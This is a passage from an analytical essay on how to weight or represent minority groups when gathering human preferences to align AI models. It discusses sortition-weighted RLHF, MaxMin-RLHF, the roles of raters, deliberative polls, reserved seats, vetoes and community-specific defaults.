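*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tests representative sampling more directly. It draws panels from 1,394 PRISM raters from many countries using leximin, the lottery that makes volunteers' chances as fair as the quotas allow. The quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

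The researchers trained one model on the ratings of a single panel drawn this way. They trained another on the ratings of all 1,394 raters, weighting each rater by their chance of selection. The two methods have the same target on average, because someone who would appear in half of the panels drawn by the lottery gets half the weight of someone who would appear in all of them. Weighting keeps far more data, although the unequal weights reduce the effective sample size below 1,394.

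They compared these models with one trained on the whole pool without weights, and one trained on 230 raters whom PRISM identifies as a representative US sample. All the models answered 3,000 questions, 40 for each of 75 clauses in the public constitution from Anthropic's 2023 exercise. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to each question five times. The table gives results for the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters. The last column is the average number of rivals that a model beat, out of four, counting the original model without this training:

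| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Whole pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |

In direct comparisons, the lottery panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8 per cent of the time, while the weighted model beat it only 52.0 per cent, where 50 would be a tie. The ranking was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but the gaps between the weighted and unweighted versions were smaller.

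Sana and colleagues take this as evidence for representative panels, but the gap between their two methods casts doubt on that interpretation. If the panel did well because it resembled the US population, weighting the whole pool to match that population should have produced much of the same benefit, but it produced about a sixth. The panel they drew may have done well by chance.

Repetition may also have helped. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models went through the small datasets many more times than the large ones, and the order of the results matches the number of passes. The order stayed the same when the researchers retrained the two models on small datasets for fewer steps, until those models had changed about as much as the others. But this still meant about 12 passes for the panel and 7 for the US sample, against 2 for the whole pool. The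 experiment did not include a model trained on 145 raters picked at random, which would have separated the effect of representativeness from the effect of a small dataset.

Even the two-point gain from weighting has another possible cause. Before applying weights, the weighted version counted each rater equally, regardless of how many comparisons they had supplied, while the unweighted version counted each comparison equally. The "US" panel was also American only in its proportions, since 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States and 27 from the UK.

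The conclusion is also limited because the experiment judged models against a constitution that came from a broadly representative sample of Americans. It therefore tested whether raters who resemble US adults produce a model that follows rules written by similar people. If a union of data workers had written the 75 clauses, a model trained on data workers' ratings might have scored best. Aiming for representativeness may bring a model closer to what a representative panel said, but the result can't show that representativeness is the right aim.

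### When averaging shortchanges a minority

A minority may need more than its proportional weight to have proportional influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a method other researchers had proposed for self-driving cars. Like the angular mean described earlier, this method treats each person's preferences as a direction, but it takes the ordinary average.

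Feffer and colleagues consider two groups whose members agree among themselves. Let *a* be the minority's share and θ the angle between the two groups' directions. The average lies at an angle *x* from the majority, where:

tan x = a sin θ / (1 − a + a cos θ)

If outcomes vary evenly in all directions, the groups disagree on a fraction θ/180 of decisions, and the minority wins a fraction x/θ of those disputes. For a minority of 30 per cent, this gives:

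| Angle between the groups | Decisions they disagree on | Disputes the minority wins | Weight share it would need to win 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% | 37.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% | 47.0% |

The minority most needs protection when the groups disagree about most things, but it then wins hardly any of the disputes. When the groups nearly agree, it wins close to its share of the few disputes they have.

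The last column shows a reason for overweighting that doesn't depend on stakes, harm or special knowledge. At an angle of 150 degrees, a group with 30 per cent of the population needs 42 per cent of the weight to win 30 per cent of disputes. But a developer would need to know the angle first, and the correction would differ for every minority and every set of norms. A proportional voting rule would address the problem more directly.

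People can also manipulate an average by misreporting their preferences. If the two groups' preferences are 90 degrees apart, the majority could report a direction 25 degrees further from the minority than its real one. If the minority reported truthfully, the average would match the majority's real preference, and the minority would lose every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups' strategies settle into a stable outcome, the majority wins all the disputes. One alternative is to pick a participant at random and follow that person's preferences. Nobody would then have a reason to lie, and each group would win its share of disputes on average, but few people would want one randomly chosen person to set a chatbot's rules.

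The model is very simplified, because real groups are divided, as the alpha scores show, and developers don't usually train chatbots by averaging directions. But the tendency also appears in trained models. The combined model that Chandak and colleagues built from 197 countries' answers leaned towards the largest bloc too.

### Protecting the group that does worst

A developer can also change the goal of training. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is doing worst. This seems to protect a minority of any size, because the goal doesn't depend on how many people are in each group.

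Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the size of the minority still mattered. They repeated a small test of the method in which a model writes film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. When the minority supplied only a few per cent of the ratings, the trained model served it badly. The minority had to supply about 20 per cent before the model served it roughly as well as the majority.

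The method can protect a group only if it has an accurate model of what the group wants. The error in a group's reward model falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of ratings from that group. If a minority's share of a dataset of fixed size rises from 1 to 20 per cent, it supplies 20 times as many ratings and the error falls to less than a quarter of what it was.

This is a good case for extra places, even without extra weight. But the 20 per cent figure shouldn't be taken as a general threshold. It comes from one small test with two artificial groups, and the error depends on the number of ratings rather than their share of the total. In a dataset ten times as large, 2 per cent might be enough.

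Mukherjee and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer. It uses everyone's ratings to learn traits that the groups share, such as a liking for clear answers, and each group's own ratings to learn how much that group values each one. In tests on film reviews, mathematics and dialogue, its responses won up to 20 per cent more often than MaxMin-RLHF's. It should help most when a minority values the same things as everyone else but in different proportions. If former prisoners care about a danger that nobody else has thought of, other people's ratings contain little information about it.

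### Deciding whose ratings to buy

Some developers save money by having AI models predict how people would rate responses and paying people for only some of the ratings. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a formula for spending a limited budget on the ratings that matter most.

Each person *i* has a score U between 0 and 1, which measures how accurately the training data represent their preferences. The developer tries to maximise:

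Σ w × (U + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The weight *w* is γ times as large for members of a chosen priority group as for anyone else. The exponent ρ controls how much extra attention goes to people whom the data represent poorly. The value of buying one more rating from someone is then roughly:

expected gain in accuracy × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

If γ and ρ are both 1, the developer buys the ratings that correct the largest expected errors. If ρ is −5 instead, a rating from a person whose score is 0.75 is worth (1.40/1.25)^6, or about two, times as much as one from a person whose score is 0.90, for the same gain in accuracy. Setting γ to 2 also doubles the value of a rating from a priority member. With both settings, the developer has about equal reason to buy the next rating from a priority member at 0.90 or an outsider at 0.75.

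The formula separates two reasons for listening to someone more, which people often confuse. One is that the person belongs to a group that may deserve priority because of what the application is for. The other is that AI models keep getting the person's preferences wrong. Either reason can apply without the other.

Ding and colleagues tested the formula on collections of invented people, with between 60 and 77 in each, and enough money to buy a fifth of the ratings. Here are the scores, out of 100, for the training data in the African collection:

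| | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| γ = 1, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| γ = 2, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The priority group gained 4 points with almost no loss in the average. With γ at 2 and ρ left at 1, the priority group gained 9 to 10 points across the four main collections, but at a greater loss to everyone else. Doubling the weight of a group with about a tenth of the people directed more than a third of all purchases to it, because its members kept being chosen for the next purchase when the choice was close. Lowering ρ limited this effect, since each purchase raised a member's score and made the next one less urgent.

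### Better data but the same model

Ding and colleagues then trained models on the data. With their main model, buying a fifth of the ratings produced 75 to 86 per cent of the improvement expected from buying them all. With a larger model from another family, it produced only 28 to 33 per cent. In both cases, ratings selected with the formula were more useful than ratings selected at random.

But the priority settings made almost no difference to the trained model. The researchers compared four combinations of γ and ρ in two collections, and none of the scores varied by more than 0.13 points. With ρ at 1, doubling the priority group's weight lowered the model's accuracy for that group by about 0.1 points in both collections. With ρ at −5, the same change raised accuracy by 0.05 points in one collection and left it unchanged in the other.

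The large gains in the data came partly from how the data were scored. A purchased rating counts as perfectly accurate, and a group that gets a third of the purchases has roughly two-thirds of its comparisons replaced with purchased ratings, so its data score has to rise. The trained model, however, had to predict the same people's preferences on new questions, and the extra ratings didn't help.

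This result is a reason to doubt that extra ratings produce a model that serves a group better. But it may understate the benefit, because the priority group was a random tenth of the invented people, so its members had nothing in common that the model could learn from the additional ratings. Former prisoners or data workers might share preferences that AI models predict badly, in which case extra ratings could teach the model more.

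The people's "true" preferences also came from a language model. But Ding and colleagues also used real survey answers from 3,130 Americans to test how the formula allocates its budget. The priority group's score rose by 8 to 10 points in that test, but the researchers didn't train a model on the answers, and the group was again a tenth of the people, chosen at random.

The trained models also received a description of each person before responding, so they could answer two people differently. A developer setting one behaviour norm for everyone has to settle disagreements that a personalised model can avoid. If the developer buys extra ratings from a group for such a norm, it could keep some of those ratings out of the training data. It could then check whether its model predicts them better than a model trained on a proportional sample does, and ask members of the group which model they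 prefer.

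## Whether answers are evidence or votes, and how to give a group voice without extra weight

When a developer asks data workers which of two models they prefer, their answers are evidence if the developer only wants to learn from them, and votes if it has promised to release whichever model they choose. People who disagree about overrepresentation often have different cases in mind.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles for raters. In one, the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every response themselves. They should answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees with a rater can overrule them. One of Coyne's examples is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them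 less than 75 per cent of the time.

Under the evidence model, raters' answers give the designers a reason to change their minds. The answers might be evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, or about what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a joke offensive.

Under the authority model, raters decide what the AI system should do, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they think the decision is mistaken. Coyne compares these raters to a small legislature. No single rater has this authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company consents.

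### Who belongs in the sample

Each role calls for a different sample and a different way of combining answers:

| Role of the answers | Whom to sample | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Treat disagreement as error |
| Evidence of a fact | People who know about the subject | Give more weight to reliable people |
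| Evidence of what a community thinks | A cross-section of that community | Keep the full spread of opinion, weighted to match the community |
| Authority | A representative sample of the public | Use a fair voting rule |

Many of the arguments for and against overrepresentation don't conflict, because some treat people's answers as votes and others treat them as evidence. Christiano's case for an equal say is about who has authority over the rule, while the argument that former prisoners know about dangers that others miss is about evidence. A developer can accept both by recruiting extra former prisoners to learn what they know, without giving the group extra weight in the vote on the rule.

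The dispute over data workers is partly of this kind too. A company that checks raters' answers against its own guidelines treats the raters as an extension of its staff. Someone who wants raters to report faults treats them as a source of evidence. Someone who wants them to have a veto treats them as an authority.

But Christiano would still disagree with Brighouse and Fleurbaey about unequal stakes, because both sides are talking about votes. Coyne doesn't settle this, because he bases raters' authority on their being representative but also allows that a developer might sometimes weight votes by group membership.

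A developer can combine some of the roles. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to get things right and because their members are chosen at random. But a developer can't combine authority with extension, because if a company recruits a representative sample and then drops everyone who disagrees with its staff, the people who remain no longer represent the public.

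### Testing the advice on three norms

Coyne recommends that developers split raters' work by type of question and choose the raters' role for each type. He would treat judgements about offensiveness as evidence of what a community thinks, judgements about medication doses as evidence of fact, and decisions about political controversies as exercises of authority.

Suppose 80 per cent of a group find a phrase about them demeaning, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. If the group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a representative sample would put the overall figure at about 21 per cent, and a developer might conclude that the phrase is fine. But if the question is how the phrase affects the people it describes, the developer should mostly ask them. "Community standards" could refer to the standards of the group or of the whole population, so Coyne's advice works only once the developer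 has said which community it means.

Even the 80 per cent figure doesn't determine what a chatbot should do. The Latina/o/x participants in Google DeepMind's focus groups wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens". But "alien" is also a term in US immigration law, and some users would see a ban as taking a political side. A developer could ask Latina/o/x people how the term affects them, and ask a wider public whether the chatbot may use it when summarising a statute.

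For a medical claim, a representative sample can be worse than useless. If people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 people is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a popular myth reduces each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. The developer should ask people who know the subject and weight them by their reliability. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false before anyone answers, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is:

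weight = log(p / (1 − p))

A pharmacist who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so the pharmacist outweighs five such people. This gives nobody grounds to complain about political equality, because the correct dose doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If the question is whether a chatbot should give the dose to a user who seems distressed, doctors and people who have been in that position can say what is likely to happen, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

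Coyne's political example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He would give this decision to the public, even though the question has a correct answer, because a refusal raises issues of democratic legitimacy. He is right that the public should decide whether the model answers, but the public shouldn't vote on who won.

The 2023 experiment with a public constitution suggests that people can set a norm of this kind without dictating the facts. The participants had asked for objectivity. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained the evidence that the landings happened, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles declined to give a view. But the public's model refused survey questions about politics more often, which lowered its match with every political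 group's answers by 2 to 3 percentage points.

All three cases involved both a question of fact and a question about what the model should do. Sorting norms by topic, as Coyne's examples do, is therefore too coarse. A developer should look for both kinds of question within each norm, overrepresent people with relevant knowledge when asking about the facts, and treat answers as votes when asking what the model should do.

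Sorting questions also gives power to whoever does it. If a developer classifies the term "illegal aliens" as a matter of offence, a Latina/o/x panel may decide on it, but if the developer classifies it as politics, the whole sample decides.

Separate ratings also have to be combined, and the weight given to each quality can change which response wins. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for avoiding offence, while response B scores 0.6 and 0.8. B wins by 0.70 to 0.65 if both qualities count equally, but A wins by 0.73 to 0.67 if accuracy counts twice as much. Coyne acknowledges this problem and points out that it affects any method that reduces several qualities to a single score.

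### Meeting separately first

A group can gain influence without extra votes if its members have a chance to prepare. In mixed discussions, people with more education and higher status tend to speak more, and members of a small group may never have discussed the issue with one another. Political scientists use the term "enclave deliberation" for discussion among people who share a viewpoint, an identity or a position in society.

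The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned that like-minded groups can talk themselves into more extreme views. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, looked for signs of this at a 2006 conference on public broadband in Silicon Valley. The organisers recruited 12 people from groups least likely to have broadband at home, including people on low incomes, disabled people and older people. The panel met over three weekends, questioned experts at a public hearing and agreed on recommendations.

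Before the conference, eight of the 12 panel members could explain the difference between broadband and dial-up, and a month afterwards 11 could. In a comparison group of 15 people who didn't take part, the number rose by one. The panel also raised two issues outside the organisers' agenda, users' privacy and public involvement in running the network. Members reported more disagreement as the weekends went on, the opposite of what Sunstein's warning implies. They argued at length about free internet access for poor households, and settled on a free or discounted service with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price one.

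These results are encouraging, but the organisers didn't run a mixed panel for comparison, so nobody knows whether one would have done as well. Siu, of Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy, argues that mixed discussion needn't reproduce social inequality if organisers create equal conditions for participants. Broadband was also a new local issue, and few people had fixed opinions about it. A group that already feels strongly about a norm might behave differently.

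The evidence is better on what happens when a group's members later join everyone else. In a deliberative poll, a large sample answers a survey, discusses the issue in small groups with access to experts, and then answers the survey again. *Ideals of Inclusion in Deliberation* (Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) describes a 2001 Australian poll on reconciliation with Indigenous people, who made up about 2.5 per cent of the population. The organisers recruited extra Indigenous participants and held regional meetings for Indigenous people beforehand. They then randomly assigned several Indigenous participants to each of about half the discussion groups and none to the rest.

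All the groups became more supportive of reconciliation policies, but the opinions of those with Indigenous members changed significantly more. James Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, wondered whether the extra places were necessary, since even groups with no Indigenous members had changed their views. He suggested that briefing materials and Indigenous experts might have been enough. Karpowitz and Raphael reply that the change was much larger in groups that included Indigenous people. The random assignment supports them on that point, although a larger change of opinion isn't always better.

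A developer could do something similar by having 30 former prisoners meet for a day to draft rules and reasons, then join the tables of a representative sample. The developer would weight everyone's final votes to match the population. The main drawback is the time and money needed for an extra meeting. The method fails if the organisers give separate meetings only to groups they already favour, or if members arrive with a position they feel bound to defend. It also does little for a group with too few members to reach most of the tables.

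### Reserved seats

The Canadian province of British Columbia reserved seats for a small group in 2003, when it set up a citizens' assembly to examine its voting system. The original plan was for one man and one woman from each of 79 electoral districts, or 158 people. According to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Citizens' Assembly request approved* (2003), the provincial cabinet then approved two more members to ensure the assembly included people of Aboriginal ancestry.

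To choose these two members, the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform contacted people from its original random list who had attended selection meetings and agreed to serve, and invited those who were Aboriginal to submit their names again. It then drew the names of one man and one woman from a hat. This kept the lottery while guaranteeing that the assembly would include Aboriginal members.

Even with the two reserved seats, Aboriginal people were underrepresented unless some of the other 158 members were also Aboriginal. The two seats were 1.25 per cent of the 160 places, while in the 2001 census Aboriginal people were a little over 4 per cent of the province's population. A proportional assembly would have had about seven Aboriginal members.

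Reserving one or two seats for a group is easy and hardly affects the balance of votes, but the people in those seats can easily become tokens. Karpowitz and Raphael describe how feeling constantly watched and having to speak for a whole group strains people and can lead them to withdraw from the discussion. Also, if 160 people split into 16 tables of ten, two reserved members will leave at least 14 tables without one.

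Karpowitz and Raphael recommend including enough members of a group for the differences within it to emerge, but they don't set a fixed percentage. Sometimes a proportional sample is large enough. A 2007 deliberative poll in Bulgaria about the Roma minority had around 255 participants. Roma people were about 10 per cent of the population, so proportional sampling gave them roughly 25 places, enough for every small discussion group to include at least one Roma participant. A minority making up 1 per cent of the population would have had only two or three places.

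### Agreement across opinion groups

In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, either of the two opinion groups that Polis found could block a statement, but that doesn't necessarily protect the people a developer is worried about.

Suppose disabled people are 2 per cent of participants and all belong to opinion group B, which contains 40 per cent of participants. They are then 5 per cent of group B. If every disabled participant rejects a statement and 90 per cent of everyone else accepts it, agreement is 90 per cent in group A and 85.5 per cent in group B. The score is 0.77, above the cut-off of 0.723, so the statement passes.

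A developer could count disabled people as a separate group, which would let them block the statement. But each new group makes it harder for any statement to pass, because the score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. If 90 per cent of every group agree, the score is 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. Requiring a fixed level of agreement in every group, such as 70 per cent, would avoid this problem, though somebody would still have to decide which groups to include.

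The method also favours statements too vague to upset anyone. The public constitution included principles favouring the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". A rule that matters a great deal to one group but puzzles everyone else will usually fail, so requiring agreement across groups can protect a minority from bad rules more easily than it can help the minority pass good ones.

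### Publishing a group's answers separately

If 90 per cent of a small group and 45 per cent of everyone else favour a rule, an overall result of 46 per cent hides the disagreement. A developer can publish the group's answers next to the overall result, so that journalists, campaigners and the company's own staff can see the difference. If the sample includes enough of the group's members to give a reliable figure, publishing it strengthens the group's case without changing how much anyone's vote counts.

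Huang and colleagues decided against such a breakdown because they were worried about privacy and didn't want to claim that a few participants spoke for a whole demographic group, though they said separate analysis might help ensure marginalised people are adequately represented. Both worries are reasonable. If only two people in a sample are Deaf and live in Wales, a detailed table could reveal how each of them answered. A developer can combine small categories and show how far members of a group disagree, but this makes the results less specific.

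Publishing a group's answers helps only if somebody pays attention to them. A company could publish a table showing that most disabled participants oppose a rule, then adopt the rule anyway. This would be harder if the company had promised to reply in writing whenever a group's answer differs sharply from the overall result, because it would have to give its reasons in public.

### A veto on named rules

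A veto gives a group much more power than publication does, without giving its votes extra weight. For example, a union of data workers could have a veto over automated systems that score its members' work, but no special power over how the model discusses elections.

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, describe something close to a veto in an imagined example about video games. A community trains a small add-on that controls how a language model portrays characters from that community. The community licenses the add-on to a games studio and can withdraw the licence if it dislikes a storyline. This power is stronger than a promise from the studio, because the community owns something the studio wants. But a studio that loses the licence might use an ordinary model to write the characters without the community's help.

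Vetoes can also produce deadlock. If people with eating disorders can veto any rule that lets a chatbot give calorie targets, and people with diabetes can veto any ban on them, neither a permission nor a ban can pass. The chatbot then carries on as before, and whoever chose its original behaviour gets their way. A developer could reduce this risk by giving each veto a narrow subject and an expiry date, and by saying in advance what happens if nobody agrees.

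The group also needs a legitimate way to decide when to use its veto. A union can hold a ballot or elect officers. People who have been stalked have no equivalent organisation, so a developer would probably choose a charity to act for them, and the charity might disagree with many of the people it represents.

### Different defaults for different communities

A developer can avoid making one group win or lose by letting communities set different defaults, meaning how a model behaves unless a user asks for something else. Peter and Devlin suggest using small sets of adjustments to a shared model, which take much less computing and storage than separate models. Communities wouldn't need one another's consent, and members who disagreed could form a new group and make their own version.

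This works well when a norm affects only the people who choose it, such as how formally a chatbot addresses them. It doesn't protect the religious minority whose members a stranger could identify from photographs. The minority could set its own default against identification, but the stranger would be using another group's default.

Peter and Devlin also think separate defaults would be wrong for a tool that advises voters, because people could end up hearing only views they already hold. They would prefer a single voter tool that sets out a range of reasonable positions. They warn that communities may not have the money or expertise to train their own versions, and that a model might reduce a varied community to a stereotype. A developer that assigns defaults automatically could also misjudge people, and a teenager who has left her family's religion shouldn't have to argue with a chatbot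 that assumes she still belongs to it.

### Would the public accept an unequal panel?

People outside a panel may object if it deliberately gives some groups extra places. Karpowitz and colleagues' broadband study offers a little evidence on this, because they asked outsiders what they thought of the panel's recommendations. Seven of the 18 experts and advisers involved in the conference replied. Their average response to the statement that they fully supported all the recommendations was 2.0, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Thirteen people who read the recommendations for a later event averaged 1.5.

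These outsiders were mostly professionals from local government, industry and digital-inclusion groups, and some had helped oversee the conference. They may have liked the recommendations and cared little about who wrote them. The seven who replied may also have been the most sympathetic.

British Columbia's voters had a much clearer say. The ACE Project, an online resource on elections, explains that any change the assembly recommended would go to a referendum without being filtered through the government. About 58 per cent voted for the assembly's proposal in 2005, just short of the 60 per cent it needed. The assembly's two reserved seats evidently didn't stop a majority from supporting its proposal, but voters were choosing an electoral system, and many may not have known about the seats.

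Neither case measures what the public thinks of overrepresentation. An experiment could test this by showing several thousand people the same chatbot rule, telling some that a representative panel wrote it and others that former prisoners made up a fifth of the panel. The researchers should include rules that help former prisoners and rules that don't, since people may accept an unusual panel only when they like its conclusions.

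### When the company has the last word

Before the 2025 survey, OpenAI ran a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which in 2023 gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) analysed the teams' reports and spoke to several of the teams. They found that most had a representative sample vote on general principles and then looked for consensus. OpenAI had encouraged this by asking for methods that could handle at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly's central criticism is that the programme rested on unspoken assumptions, above all that participation must work at a large scale, but also that it should shape a single general-purpose model and produce agreed principles from a representative sample.

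They argue that small groups remain marginal in such exercises, even when the sample represents them accurately, because larger voting blocs outnumber them and the organisers decide in advance what to ask. Only one of the ten teams specifically recruited groups that a representative sample might neglect, namely disabled people in the United States and people from the Global South.

Their small focus group with teachers in Kolkata shows how much the question can matter. They expected complaints that ChatGPT's examples were too Western. The teachers weren't much bothered by that and were more concerned that students might learn to predict quiz questions if teachers across the country used ChatGPT to write them. A survey asking the teachers to vote on principles about cultural bias would probably have missed this concern, even if every participant had been a teacher in Kolkata.

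Moats and Ganguly also note that the results didn't bind OpenAI, though they hadn't expected a pilot to be binding. They quote Marci Harris of POPVOX, who said that without something at stake such exercises are merely "market research". Several teams told them that OpenAI didn't seem very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. OpenAI also kept the final say over its 2025 survey, as Anthropic did over its 2023 exercise. Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models.

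Suppose that, under these conditions, participants vote on 100 possible rules, of which the company would privately accept 40 and reject 60. Giving a group extra places in the sample or extra weight can change which rules win, and may get the company to adopt one of the 40 that it would otherwise never have considered. But it can't get any of the 60 adopted unless the vote, or the publicity around it, changes the company's mind.

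By Coyne's standard, participants have no authority if the company can freely ignore their decisions, even when it calls the process democratic. He warns that a company can use claims of democracy to appear less responsible for its model's behaviour while keeping most of the control. If OpenAI or Anthropic wants people's answers only as evidence, it can say so, and the public will know to hold the company responsible for the result.

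A developer could also give up some control. Coyne compares this to a government setting up an independent agency to make decisions. The developer could promise to adopt any rule that wins a stated majority, with listed exceptions, such as rules that would break the law. An outside body could decide when an exception applies. The developer might start with a few norms where a mistake would be easy to reverse.

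Binding votes would make unequal weights harder to defend. Karpowitz and Raphael describe public forums on domestic violence in West Virginia in 2002 and 2003 that deliberately overrepresented the people most affected, including victims and perpetrators. They think this was probably a strength, partly because the forums were one stage in a longer process and didn't make the final decision. If a developer gave former prisoners a fifth of the votes on a rule it had promised to adopt, everyone else would have a much better reason to ask for a justification.
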